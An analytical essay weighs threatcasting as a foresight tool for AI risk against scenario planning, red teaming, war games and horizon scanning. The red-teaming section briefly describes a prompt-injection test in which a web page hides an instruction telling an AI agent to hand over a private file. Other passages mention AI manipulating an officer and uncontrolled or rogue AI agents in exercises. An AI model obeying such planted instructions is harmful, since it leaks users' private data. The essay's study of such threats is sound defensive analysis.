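# Threatcasting as a foresight tool for AI risk and governance

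## How a Threatcasting exercise works and what its 2021 book claims

Threatcasting is a workshop method for imagining threats about ten years ahead and planning how to disrupt, mitigate or recover from them. Small groups of soldiers, officials, business people and academics listen to experts, write a short story about one person who encounters a future threat, and then work backwards from the story to steps that people could take now. It is a form of foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Like most foresight methods, it is not meant to predict which future will occur. *Threatcasting* (Johnson, Vanatta and Coon, 2021), which is half textbook and half practitioner's handbook, gives the fullest account of the method.

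Brian David Johnson developed the method at Intel, where he was chief futurist. Intel took about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, so it needed some idea of what people would want from computers a decade later. Johnson called his technique for this futurecasting. According to Johnson and Vanatta's *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, the threat version emerged in 2007 as a variation on it. The Army Cyber Institute, a military think tank at West Point, later took it up, and in 2017 Arizona State University opened a Threatcasting Lab as a joint venture with the institute. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) describes an early workshop on weaponised AI, held in May 2017 as a follow-up to an August 2016 workshop at West Point on the weaponisation of data.

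The book's three authors all help run threatcasting workshops. The publisher's biographies describe Johnson as a futurist and professor of practice at Arizona State, and Natalie Vanatta as an Army cyber officer with a doctorate in applied mathematics who leads a research team at the institute. Cyndi Coon, who trained as an artist, is the lab's chief of staff. She also founded and runs Laboratory5, a company that builds scenarios for government agencies, the military and non-profits. She is producing director of the university's Weaponized Narrative Initiative, which hosted a two-day threatcasting workshop of about 50 people in May 2019 (ASU News, *Fighting the threats of the future now*, 2019).

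### The six phases

The book divides the exercise into six phases, numbered 0 to 5, and Johnson and colleagues say an analyst may not skip a phase or start one before finishing the tasks of the last. Vanatta and Johnson (2018), in *Threatcasting*, a technical note for a defence-modelling journal, had only four phases, but the difference is mostly in the numbering. In the note, the choice of themes and experts came before the first numbered phase, and the writing-up was part of the last one. The book makes each a separate phase. Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, still describe four phases but add a "Phase Zero" before them.

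Phase 0 is the preparation for the workshop. The lead analyst first writes down the foundation: the topic, a research question, and the area where the findings will be used. The analyst then recruits a team, invites participants, drafts the workbooks and collects the prompts. A prompt is expert material, usually a recorded talk of ten to fifteen minutes, that the groups draw on for their stories. To choose the themes, organisers ask senior people inside and outside the field what worries them most and what they think nobody is working on. Most participants are practitioners in the field, joined by a few outliers, trained futurists and young people. ASU News' *Looking for trouble in all the right places* (2021) also lists science fiction writers.

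*Thinking Like a Futurist* (Brown, 2021), an Arizona State doctoral dissertation with Johnson on its committee, shows most clearly how much depends on this preparation. Brown points out that the experts and participants generate all the data the analysts later work on, and that choosing them already involves an early assessment of how the threat might appear. He offers this as a reason to take care. It is also a reason for some caution about the results, because the choice of people may already determine a good part of them.

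In Phase 1, participants turn the prompts into numbered lists. Everyone hears the experts, and groups of three or four then pick out the key points of a talk, note what each could imply for the future, mark it as positive or negative, and suggest what "we" should do about it. "We" can mean anything from the small group to the human race.

In Phase 2, called futurecasting, each group rolls a 20-sided die for each expert and takes the point with that number from the expert's list. The dice are there because people left to choose for themselves pick the easy points that fit the future they already expect. At the 2017 workshop, the six lists held between 10 and 20 points each, 90 in total, which allows some 9.4 million combinations of one point per expert. In the workbook that Johnson and colleagues reprint, groups get five minutes for this and are told not to be afraid of points that conflict.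 One more roll decides the adversary, a criminal organisation if the number is even and a state-sponsored one if it is odd. The dice do disrupt people's habits of selection, but only among points that an expert made and a participant thought worth writing down, so they cannot introduce a threat that nobody in the room raised.

The group uses the points it has rolled to invent a person with a family, a job and a home, and then the "event" through which the threat reaches that person. The book calls the resulting threat story a science fiction prototype and sums up its formula as a person in a place doing a thing. Halfway through, the group switches to the adversary's view of the same event. It works out which barriers stand in the way, which technology is still missing, which partners the adversary must win over and what training the attack would take. This is perhaps the most useful step,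 since explaining how someone could cause the event is much harder than describing what happens to the victim. Moderators, typically trained futurists, go from table to table questioning the plausibility of what they hear.

In Phase 3, the groups turn the finished story into a plan by backcasting, which means working backwards from an imagined future to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it. They identify gates, which are actions within the defenders' control that could disrupt the threat, mitigate it or help with recovery. They also identify flags, which are events outside the defenders' control that signal the threat is getting closer. One group in 2017 imagined a compromised AI system letting contaminated food through the port of Galveston. Its gates included reforming the government's acquisition process, and its flags included the spread of AI systems through industry. The groups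 also set milestones for the next four years and the four after that, and report to the room. They then go back to the dice, and normally complete Phases 2 and 3 three or four times in a one- or two-day workshop.

After the participants leave, the analysts begin Phase 4, post-analysis. They sort the stories in the workbooks into themes, findings and recommendations, with a list of actions to take and indicators to watch. Phase 5 turns these into something the client will read. The book covers both traditional and alternative ways of delivering findings. As an example of an alternative format, Vanatta and Johnson's note describes a four-page graphic novella about an officer radicalised by an AI, meant for senior leaders without the time or inclination to read a technical report.

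### Why ten years

The ten-year horizon came from Intel's product cycle, but Johnson and colleagues defend it on other grounds. A decade outlasts most political administrations, executive appointments and projects, and usually the participants' current jobs, so they can set aside what they would otherwise defend. It also reaches past the ordinary strategic plan, which covers a few quarters or perhaps two to five years. Current research still has some bearing on a threat ten years away, and there is time to prevent it. In their 2018 note, Vanatta and Johnson add that, for the Army, ten years falls in a gap between the period that operational forces look at and the point where the long-term thinking of its Training and Doctrine Command begins.

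These reasons mostly concern people and their schedules. None depends on how fast the subject is changing, and the book applies the same ten-year span to wildfires and cyber warfare. For AI, a decade may well be too long for present research to be much of a guide, and the horizon would then lose one of the advantages the book claims for it.

### Group 1214 and the robot army

In May 2017, 47 participants met at Arizona State for a two-day workshop and produced 22 threat stories. Six experts supplied the prompts. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell spoke on how to interrogate AI, the writer Sam Harris on whether we can build it without losing control of it, Dave Gioe on intelligence gathering, Paul Thomas on economics and Andre LeBlanc on AI in industry. Vanatta, one of the organisers, summarised interviews about cyber growth and people's relationship with machines.

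Because Johnson and colleagues printed the raw workbooks in their 2017 report, it is possible to follow a single group from the dice to the recommendations. Group 1214 rolled a state-sponsored adversary and these points, the last of them as a wild card:

- AI is another manifestation of what it means to be human.
- There is an unregulated race to create the first super-intelligent AI.
- People with security clearances are at more risk than ever.
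- "Opportunity casting" versus threatcasting.
- The next generation of AI will be adaptive, self-learning and intuitive, with a "metaphysical singularity" to match.
- Will covert operations still be possible once sensors are everywhere?
- A society of modern separatists will have rejected AI and digital life.

(The 2018 note has a slightly different list of six, with a point about re-examining economic and risk models in place of the fourth, and without the question about covert operations.)

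The group's story concerns Gill Bates, a technology billionaire whose AI makes the distribution of electricity in cities more efficient. In 2024 he moves his American research team to a small, wealthy Middle Eastern state that has offered him tax relief and where a childhood friend is president of the university. By 2027 the AI is running an army of robots. The host state sends a small strike force against a neighbour, and Gill recognises his own work in the choice of targets, because a system that can identify the points most important to a city's power supply can also be used to choose which ones to destroy. His researchers had been studying the grids of the surrounding countries to help the AI learn, and his friend has been passing the technology to the government. Gill appeals to the United States for help, the host invades a second neighbour, and the robots begin to hit targets that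 were never part of the original system, a sign that the AI is now learning outside the laboratory.

The adversary's obstacle was expertise. The host state had money but could not build such an AI itself, so it needed Gill. It also needed an industrial partner willing to build the army discreetly, since the group noted that tanks without seats might raise alarms.

It proposed three gates, and the workbook asks who is responsible for each:

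| Gate | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Identify dual-use AI, and track research that others could turn into weapons | The US government, the international community, academia and AI researchers |
| Secure national infrastructure and build back-ups for critical systems | Governments around the world |
| Make AI research an open, collective human endeavour, not a national or corporate one | AI researchers and governments |

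Vanatta and Johnson concede that the third gate is more an aspiration than an action. It also fits the story poorly, because only a lack of knowledge held the host state back, and open research would presumably have supplied some of that without the state having to lure a billionaire. The group's first milestone also conflicts with the gate, since it would restrict what American researchers may do abroad with AI that others could weaponise. Other milestones include an international body to oversee AI development, a kill switch for technology that could become a weapon, and a force that a hostile AI could not take over because it has no networked equipment. The group named these soldiers "Equipped With Only Kinetic System" troops, whose initials spell the name of the forest creatures in *Star Wars*. The separatists from the wild card play no part in the plot, and are reflected mainly in that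 joke and in the story's title, "Revenge of the Luddites". The dice's influence on a story seems to vary a good deal from point to point.

Still, the exercise achieved one thing its designers wanted. The group found a concrete way that a power-grid optimiser, which is not an obvious weapon, could become one.

### What the authors claim for it

In their preface, Johnson and colleagues write that other organisations began to adopt the method after it had proved effective at Intel and in Silicon Valley. They support this with a list of uses. People at Intel drew on Johnson's work to plan the workforce and software that a new chip would need, to look for partners and possible acquisitions, and to write patents. The marketing team liked it because a vision of the future gets customers excited. This is decent evidence that colleagues found the work useful. But to be effective, a method of this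 kind would have to reveal a threat or help avert one, and they name no such threat at Intel in the preface. Most of the listed uses also concern futures that the company wanted, with products that people would buy, so they seem to support futurecasting in general more than threatcasting, the offshoot that focuses on threats.

The book also claims that the method can reveal threats that ordinary planning misses. It argues that most plans start from current conditions and assume incremental change over a few years, so a ten-year view widens the range of futures and could turn up something new. This is plausible, but it supports any method that looks ten years ahead, not the use of stories, dice or mixed groups in particular. Supporting those would require comparing the threats from a workshop with those the same organisation's planners had already written down, but the book instead offers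 an anecdote at the start of its first chapter.

Johnson describes meeting Rhett Hernandez, a retired general and the first commander of US Army Cyber Command, on the steps of the West Point library one winter day. Some months earlier, Hernandez had taken part in a session Johnson led in the library on the future of cyber warfare. Hernandez was excited about breaking international news involving a new technology. He said it was exactly what they had discussed in the session, and what mattered to him was that it came as no surprise: "We have a plan." Johnson does not name the event or the technology, describe the plan, or say whether anyone put it into effect, so readers cannot check how close the match was. One match would also not be very surprising, because a single workshop can produce more than twenty stories, and the news over a few months will probably resemble one of them. The anecdote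 does show that a senior officer felt better prepared, which is worth something, but it cannot show that he was better prepared.

The claim that the method yields actions and indicators for a specific organisation is better supported, because it is mostly about how the method is designed. An analyst who follows the book must name an area of application before inviting anyone, and the groups must fill in gates, flags and milestones before they finish. But the resulting actions may not suit the organisation. Group 1214 met at a workshop that the Army Cyber Institute helped set up, yet it assigned its three gates to governments around the world, the international community and AI researchers at large, and gave the Army no specific task. Brown maintains that the real gatekeepers are the project's clients, and by that standard the group's plan would need much more work in post-analysis.

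Johnson and colleagues are modest about prediction. They write that the method is "not a crystal ball" and that its purpose is to provide a range of threats in time for people to do something about them. They cite Eisenhower's 1957 remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. His point was that an emergency never arrives in the form people expected, but those who have thought hard about it will adjust faster. This position is sensible, and it lowers the standard the method has to meet. It is also a little at odds with the Hernandez story two pages earlier, which is impressive only because the session seems to have got something right.

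The same tension predates the book. In their 2017 magazine article, Johnson and Vanatta used the atomic bomb to show the limits of the method. They thought participants in a 1935 session would hardly have imagined the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody can "cast" a threat that nobody can imagine. A year later, Vanatta and Johnson returned to the example in the conclusion of their technical note. They repeated that threatcasting is no crystal ball, but claimed that it "could have gotten us closer to a Hiroshima prediction than most". They give no argument for this, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it. The claim also has little historical support. H. G. Wells had published a novel about atomic weapons in 1914, as the 2017 workshop report mentions, so a group meeting in 1935 would not have lacked the idea. Its members would have needed a reason to take that story more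 seriously than the many others they could have told, and rolling dice would not have given them one.

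## How it differs from scenario planning, red teaming and war games

Threatcasting borrows openly from older methods, and an organisation worried about AI could often use one of those instead. The differences are easiest to see with a single risk, such as an AI radicalising an officer, the subject of the graphic novella.

*Engineering a Traitor* (Johnson, 2019) follows Captain Jake Roberts, a US Army engineer whose colleagues leave him out and secretly bully him until he no longer trusts his commanding officer. An AI has been steering events for a year to bring him to this point. Scott, in *These Army Graphic Novels Predict the Future of Cyber Warfare*, writes that the attackers choose news that will make him despair, and WORLD's *Color of war* reports that they impersonate his relatives online. At his breaking point, he hooks a small device into a smart building's maintenance system. A missile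 attack on Houston then goes undetected, thousands of civilians die, and Roberts is convicted as a traitor.

Vanatta and Johnson wrote this story themselves, around a threat that the 2017 workshop groups had already explored. They explain that the groups produced more than ten stories about AI surveillance and coercion, but that these had only indirect ties to military life. Readers have to supply the gates and flags themselves, prompted by questions in the afterword about how they might detect such a threat and what they could do about it.

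The table compares threatcasting with five other methods that could take on the same risk.

| Method | Starts from | What participants do | What comes out | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatcasting | Expert talks and dice | Invent a harm to one person, take the attacker's view, work backwards | Many bad futures, with gates and flags | Informed imagination |
| Scenario planning | A few large uncertainties | Build contrasting futures and try a strategy in each | A small set of futures, good and bad | Judgement about how a strategy would fare |
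| Red teaming | A system, plan or assumption that exists now | Attack it | A list of weaknesses | Demonstration |
| War game | A crisis and opposing roles | Move, and respond to the other side | A record of decisions | Players' observed choices |
| Horizon scanning | Recent developments and early signs of change | Collect concerns and sort them | Themes and research questions | Expert opinion |
| Future-back threat modelling | A future loss to one organisation | Find the assumptions that make the loss seem unlikely, and test them | Revised assumptions and decisions | Test results, where a test is possible |

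### Scenario planning and "AI 2027"

Scenario planners build a small set of contrasting futures and test a strategy against each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, is a recent example. Its analysts began in 2023 with five uncertainties, such as how capable AI will become and how far nations will cooperate. They took two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations, and discarded the inconsistent ones. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative of the 13 that remained. For the 2026 update, the office made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty and again wrote five scenarios. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, while in "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

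The British analysts discarded odd combinations, whereas a threatcasting group has to make a story out of whatever it rolls. This helps produce surprising stories, but it makes them harder to compare. The five British scenarios all have a position on the same six scales and leave out any future action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each and see where it fails. Two threat stories from the same workshop may differ in almost everything, so if a gate works in one and not in the other, nobody can tell why.

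In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each, they describe what AI could do by 2030 in nine areas, from language to robotics. Like the Government Office for Science, they give no probabilities. Their evidence stops in October 2025, and they still consider a plateau at roughly that month's level of capability plausible. The Government Office for Science's scenarios, published in June 2026, include a slowdown but no stall. Even scenarios designed to be broad can date quickly, which adds to the doubt about a ten-year horizon for AI.

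An Army planner could use the British scenarios to test the service's precautions against insider threats. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, but capable systems are widely available and security measures struggle to contain the harm, so a militia could plausibly run the operation against Captain Roberts. In "Augmented Growth", where international standards keep systems mostly secure, perhaps only a state could. This difference matters because press accounts of the novella differ on who the attackers are. Scott calls them a militia, and WORLD calls them foreign agents. But the five futures would be unlikely to lead the planner to a forged message from a relative or a device in a maintenance system. OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* includes manipulation among ten priority risks, in the same item as disinformation and fraud.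 That item is too general to identify a victim or a first step, and it is hard to see what an army would do differently because of it.

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is instead a single detailed narrative in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of its co-authors suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that most of the futures the team considered plausible were slower. The scenario therefore has a rough likelihood attached, which neither threatcasters nor the British analysts provide for theirs. It also has two endings, "Race" and "Slowdown". *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes "Race" as the only realistic path and "Slowdown" as an exercise in hope. If that is right, testing a plan against both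 endings covers only one realistic outcome.

Like a threat story, "AI 2027" appeals to readers largely because of its detail. But it is about the race to build superhuman AI, a scale too large to help someone who wants to protect Captain Roberts. Threatcasting has the reverse problem, because it can describe one officer's year very closely while leaving open what sort of world he lives in.

### Red teaming

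In red teaming, people act as adversaries to find weaknesses in an existing system, plan or assumption. AI developers do this to their own models. For example, testers might give an AI agent a task that involves reading a web page, and hide an instruction on the page to hand over a private file. If the agent obeys, the developer can fix the weakness and have the testers try again.

Threatcasting borrows the adversary's viewpoint but has no such test. Workshop participants cannot find out whether their account of the attacker's obstacles is right. The nearest thing to a test in Vanatta and Johnson's note is a West Point student thesis. In it, Nolan Hedglin began to turn one workshop's future into an agent-based simulation, in which software actors such as users, attackers and defenders interact by fixed rules. Such a simulation can expose a gap in a story's logic, but it cannot show that the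 weakness exists in the real world, because the modeller chooses the rules.

Parts of the Roberts story would suit a red team well. The novella is set in 2027, so much of what looked remote to a group in 2017 can now be tried. Testers could ask current models to imitate a relative's writing from public posts, and see whether the models refuse and whether consenting volunteers can spot the forgery. They could also try to attach an unauthorised device to a real building's maintenance system, since the story's ending depends on such a system accepting one.

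A red team could not test the central part of the story, though, because no ethical tester can spend a year isolating an officer to see if he breaks. It could show that each tool works, but not whether the tools together would turn a loyal person into a traitor. It would also probably never think to examine the officer's family and the building's maintenance system together, because it normally starts with a particular system and a limit on what it may attack.

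### War games and crisis exercises

In a war game, players take opposing roles and respond to one another's moves, so an attacker whose first plan fails can try a second. A group in a threatcasting workshop also imagines an adversary, but no opposing player responds, so the attacker in its story can do whatever the plot requires. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés worked through a hypothetical Arctic crisis and an AI system played the opposing state. The institute wanted to know whether such a system could credibly simulate a state's behaviour, including its objectives and the points at which it would escalate.

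Many exercises about AI crises have no opposing team and are better called tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Ten to sixteen participants play senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. In the first turn, they face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted a faster way to establish who was responsible, back-up systems for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis.

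RAND has used the format widely. Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, cover another ten, in which 119 participants dealt with AI-generated viruses. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran a similar exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model because they had no independent way to assess it.

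This is better evidence than a threat story provides, because real decision-makers needed something they did not have. But it is evidence about the officials, not about AI. It doesn't show whether criminals would exploit a government's favourite model in that way, because the designers had decided that in advance.

Repeating the same scenario with several groups also makes their results easier to compare. Smith and colleagues could compare four groups because all of them faced the same crisis, whereas threatcasting groups each write about a different one. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further and ran crisis games as a randomised trial. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that varying what experienced players knew about a rival power's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Threatcasters could adopt part of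 this approach with almost no extra effort. If they gave several groups the same dice rolls, they would learn how much of a story comes from the prompts and how much from the participants.

In a war game about Captain Roberts, one player might be his commander, another a social media company and a third the attacker. The commander notices that Roberts is isolated and moves him to another unit. The attacker picks a different officer. The company finds the forged accounts and has to decide whether to tell the Army, and soon the players are arguing about who may read a soldier's private messages. They would probably reach this argument within an hour, while a story about a successful attack can easily leave it out. But they would learn little about the manipulation, because a game played in an afternoon can't make them feel a year of loneliness.

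### Horizon scanning and working back from a loss

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging trends and risks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day exercise held in Valencia in March 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Thirty experts worked in three groups. On the first day they listed likely uses of agents and the security and privacy problems these could cause. On the second day they listed what makes the problems hard to solve, and on the third, what researchers, developers and policymakers could do. People wrote down ideas alone, then met in groups of four or five to cluster them. Each evening's summary fed into the next day's work.

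The order is close to that of a threatcasting workshop, but the output is very different. Jenkins and colleagues arrive at four broad themes. Under the first, on responsibility, they point out that investigators need detailed logs to trace an agent's mistakes, but that these logs are also a form of surveillance. Threatcasters might notice this conflict if one of their stories depended on it. A scan covers a field more evenly and can address problems that involve no malicious actor.

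It would serve Captain Roberts less well. Jenkins and colleagues mention manipulation as one way an agent's behaviour can go wrong, and they warn that people disclose too much to systems that seem human. But they focus on people who use agents, and Roberts never chose to use the AI that ruins him. A reader also could not tell from a list of themes who might be in his position or what the attacker would do first.

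Vu (2026), a security practitioner, sets out a method in *Future-Back Threat Modeling* that looks much more like threatcasting. Vu first described the method in 2025. It also starts in the future and works backwards, but from a loss to a particular organisation, and it does not stop at a plan. Analysts ask which present assumptions make the loss seem unlikely, turn each into a hypothesis, and look for evidence against it with red-team exercises, decoy systems or reviews. Vu also uses "flags" and "gates", but defines them differently. A flag is still an early sign, but it points to an assumption that needs checking. A gate is a review at which managers decide what to do with the evidence, whereas in threatcasting it is the protective action itself.

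For the Houston attack, the assumptions might be that an officer can recognise a forged message from a relative, that colleagues would report a change in his behaviour, and that the maintenance system rejects unknown devices. Vu gives a similar example of a financial company that assumes it can tell authentic stories about itself from synthetic ones. Stating the risk this way lets an organisation start investigating it soon, but it limits imagination somewhat, because the analysts have to know which loss they fear before they begin.

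Vu's evidence is thin so far. The one worked case used a decoy that imitated the control interface of a commercial firewall. It attracted probes that matched publicly reported attacks, though the probes may have been routine automated scanning. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, so the case is weak evidence that the method helps with future threats. Vu calls the case an illustration and says the framework still needs comparative studies.

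### Does it combine the best of the older methods?

Vanatta and Johnson name several methods they drew on and claim that threatcasting uses the strengths of those methods while minimising their weaknesses. They do not list these strengths and weaknesses or compare results, so the claim can only be judged by which parts of the methods they kept.

Threatcasting's use of many experts who may disagree comes from the Delphi method. In a classic Delphi study, however, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. In threatcasting, the experts record a talk once, under their own names, and other people decide which points to keep. Vanatta and Johnson think the participants' contributions make threatcasting better than ordinary Delphi. The participants may add practical knowledge, but the experts lose the chance to correct one another.

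Threatcasters took from scenario planning the aim of breaking up fixed ideas about the future, and they use dice to help do this. They dropped the shared set of uncertainties that lets people test a strategy. Of the methods they borrowed, they changed backcasting the most. John Robinson, whom Vanatta and Johnson quote, meant it as a way to work back from a *desirable* future and find out whether it was physically feasible and which policies it would take. Threatcasters keep the backward steps but mostly leave out the feasibility study.

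The claim is about half right. The designers kept the parts that help people come up with ideas but dropped many of those that help check or compare them. That may be sensible for a one- or two-day workshop, but it mostly replaces the old weaknesses with different ones.

Brown claims that none of the more than 25 methods in a 2008 review explicitly does what threatcasting does. He argues that other methods tend to look for a better future, while threatcasting looks for futures to avoid. This contrast is too sharp, because Brown himself notes that Herman Kahn, a founder of scenario planning, did not explicitly seek preferred futures, and Vanatta and Johnson write that some of the futures from threatcasting are desirable. Johnson also dates threatcasting to 2007, only a year before the review, so the review cannot cover any similar methods developed between 2008 and 2021, when Brown wrote.

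*Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box* (Fox, 2018), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposes a procedure for finding the worst uses of technologies likely to reach the market in five to ten years. A team that includes science fiction writers scans for new technologies, brainstorms short scenarios, has a red team attack them and ranks those that remain. The team then writes up the worst twelve in detail and ranks them again to produce a to-do list for research and development. The procedure overlaps heavily with threatcasting, but threatcasting workshops don't rank scenarios, and Fox's phases don't include gates and flags.

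Threatcasting remains distinctive in combining a story about one person, a turn playing the adversary, and a plan made of gates and flags. Brown's claim is fair if it means only that. But any method that combines enough elements will differ from the others, and that difference is not evidence that it works better.

### Where it fits in a sequence

Threatcasting seems most useful early on, after a horizon scan has suggested topics and before anyone spends money on a test. Vanatta and Johnson propose that strategists wargame the futures it produces. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to write vignettes for their own sectors within its scenarios, and threat stories could fill that role. A workshop might set the story of Captain Roberts in both "Open Frontier" and "Augmented Growth" and see which gates apply in both. This would restore some of the comparison lost by using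 dice.

After that, somebody has to break the story into parts. A red team can test the forged messages and the maintenance system now, while a war game suits the question of who would notice and what they could legally do. Fox's sequence is worth copying, because his team writes scenarios up in full only after a red team has attacked the short versions, whereas threatcasting groups complete every story before anyone sorts them.

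A narrative can be turned into a game. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes, from a player's perspective, an exercise set in a world where AI develops as fast as in "AI 2027". About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, and the writer played a rogue AI. War games can also inform a narrative, and "AI 2027" drew on them for its scenario.

When a story is passed along, people may stop questioning it. Players in a game normally accept the premise, and after a dozen officials have spent an afternoon on Captain Roberts, his story may seem more likely than it did in the workshop, although nobody has learned anything new about how likely it is. Handing over the story's weakest assumptions with it would help. Some organisations should skip the workshop for now. A ministry that is about to let an AI agent read its email already has a system to attack, and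 should have a red team attack it first.

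## Whether the stories mislead and the warning signs can be checked

A threat story needs detail to be useful. Group 1214 could start looking for gates only once Gill Bates had a laboratory, a friend and a host country. But each added detail makes a story less likely, because it is one more thing that has to come true. It also makes the story easier to picture, and people often judge such stories to be more likely.

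### Why a fuller story can seem likelier

In *A Widening Attack Plain*, the report on the Army Cyber Institute's August 2016 workshop, Johnson retells a story set in Brooklyn in 2025. Terrorists hack millions of smart refrigerators, which all order milk at once. The automated supply chain prioritizes the milk, so spare parts for the port's broken radiation scanners stay in a Pennsylvania warehouse, and a dirty bomb arrives in a container that nobody inspects.

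Suppose the chance of a dirty bomb getting through that port within ten years is 1 in 100 and, if one does, the chance that hacked refrigerators helped is a generous 1 in 20. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Whatever the numbers, the full story can't be more likely than a bomb getting through, because the full story includes a bomb getting through. Rating the full story as more likely is the conjunction fallacy.

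The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the conjunction fallacy, reported in 1983 that professionals commit it too. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, although the second cannot happen without the first. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

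Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports an exercise closer to what happens in a workshop. Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan, before and after they worked through scenarios of how each could come about. Only one future in each set could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. After the exercise they added up to well over 100%, because the experts had found reasons to believe in each future without lowering their probabilities for the others. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters, and it reduced their lead in accuracy. This is a problem for threatcasting, which depends on people being open to unfamiliar futures.

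Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) found a milder effect in field experiments on long-range investment decisions. Practitioners judged an investment before and after considering how it would fare in different scenarios. Using several scenarios did not change their confidence on average. But they liked an investment more after a scenario in which it did well and less after one in which it did badly, and they came to prefer flexible options.

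Neither study tested threatcasting. A group that gives no probabilities cannot make them add up to 150%, and a story about an unlikely attack may still expose a real weakness. But people judge the odds even when nobody asks them to, and someone eventually has to decide which gate to spend money on. Leaving out the numbers mostly makes those judgements harder to correct. If practitioners' judgement follows the outcome of the scenario, as it did in the study by Phadnis and colleagues, a workshop in which nearly every story contains a successful attack will probably push everyone's judgement in the same direction. Organisers could easily measure this by asking participants for the probability of some broad event, such as a deadly attack on a port, before the first roll of the dice and again at the end.

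### Who gains from a frightening story

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They think a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water is most likely, and they expect a public and political revolt to follow. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

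Lawson (2026), who has written a book on predictions of cyber doom, argues in *The Day After 2* that such exercises follow a thirty-year-old script from the cybersecurity debate. Serious people imagine a disaster, journalists treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and the fear helps whoever told the story get the policy they want. He compares the exercises to content marketing aimed at Congress. One of his examples is a 1996 RAND study that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States is now at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

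One poor prediction from 1996 cannot show that attacks using today's AI will be equally feeble, but Lawson's point about evidence does not depend on that prediction. A scenario may alert people to a danger they had overlooked, but the fact that someone, even someone important, has imagined an attack is very weak evidence that it will happen. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 similarly criticizes the polished website for "AI 2027" as "a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers". Most policy reports also try to influence policymakers, so it matters more whether the authors are open about it.

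Lawson still says it is important to think ahead and make contingency plans. He quotes the same Eisenhower remark that appears in the threatcasting book, and accepts that political scientists have been making war games more systematic.

The 2016 workshop provides evidence for both sides of this argument. Its gates included recommendations that the Cyber Institute should use its own events to champion the threats the workshop had identified, and that Army forces should become recognised as a credible source of cyber expertise. Johnson also announced that the Threatcasting Lab would run ten more workshops over five years. These details strongly support the sceptics. But Johnson also wrote that the Army had very little role to play against attacks that manipulate individuals, and that it would often be inappropriate for the Army to act. A sponsor trying to expand its role would probably have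 cut that passage.

Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, goes further and blames too much imagination for the failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001. The official commission blamed a "failure of imagination", a phrase that people who warn about AI now repeat. Lawson, who worked on a database of chemical and biological terrorism as an intern in 1999, remembers officials considering so many exotic threats that they did not know which to focus on. This is good evidence of where their attention went, but it is less clear that they would have focused on hijackers if they had considered fewer scenarios.

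Dan Cox and Bruce Stanley, who teach officers at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, defend fiction in Grounded Curiosity's *Getting the Future Wrong*. They accept that executives can become so taken with one well-written future that they plan for it as if it were fact. But they think every method fails at prediction, including those that rely on data. They write that it is fine to get the future wrong, as long as leaders "do it a hundred different ways" by seeing as many different futures as possible.

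Their remedy, producing many futures, is very close to what Lawson complains of. A hundred futures do keep a general from becoming too attached to one, but they also give him a hundred things to worry about. Variety helps only if someone then decides which futures deserve attention, and a threatcasting workshop leaves that decision until later.

### Flags, forecasts and triggers

Flags, or warning signs, could help with that decision, because a story ought to stop influencing people if its flags never appear. Vanatta and Johnson add that a flag should have an irreversible effect.

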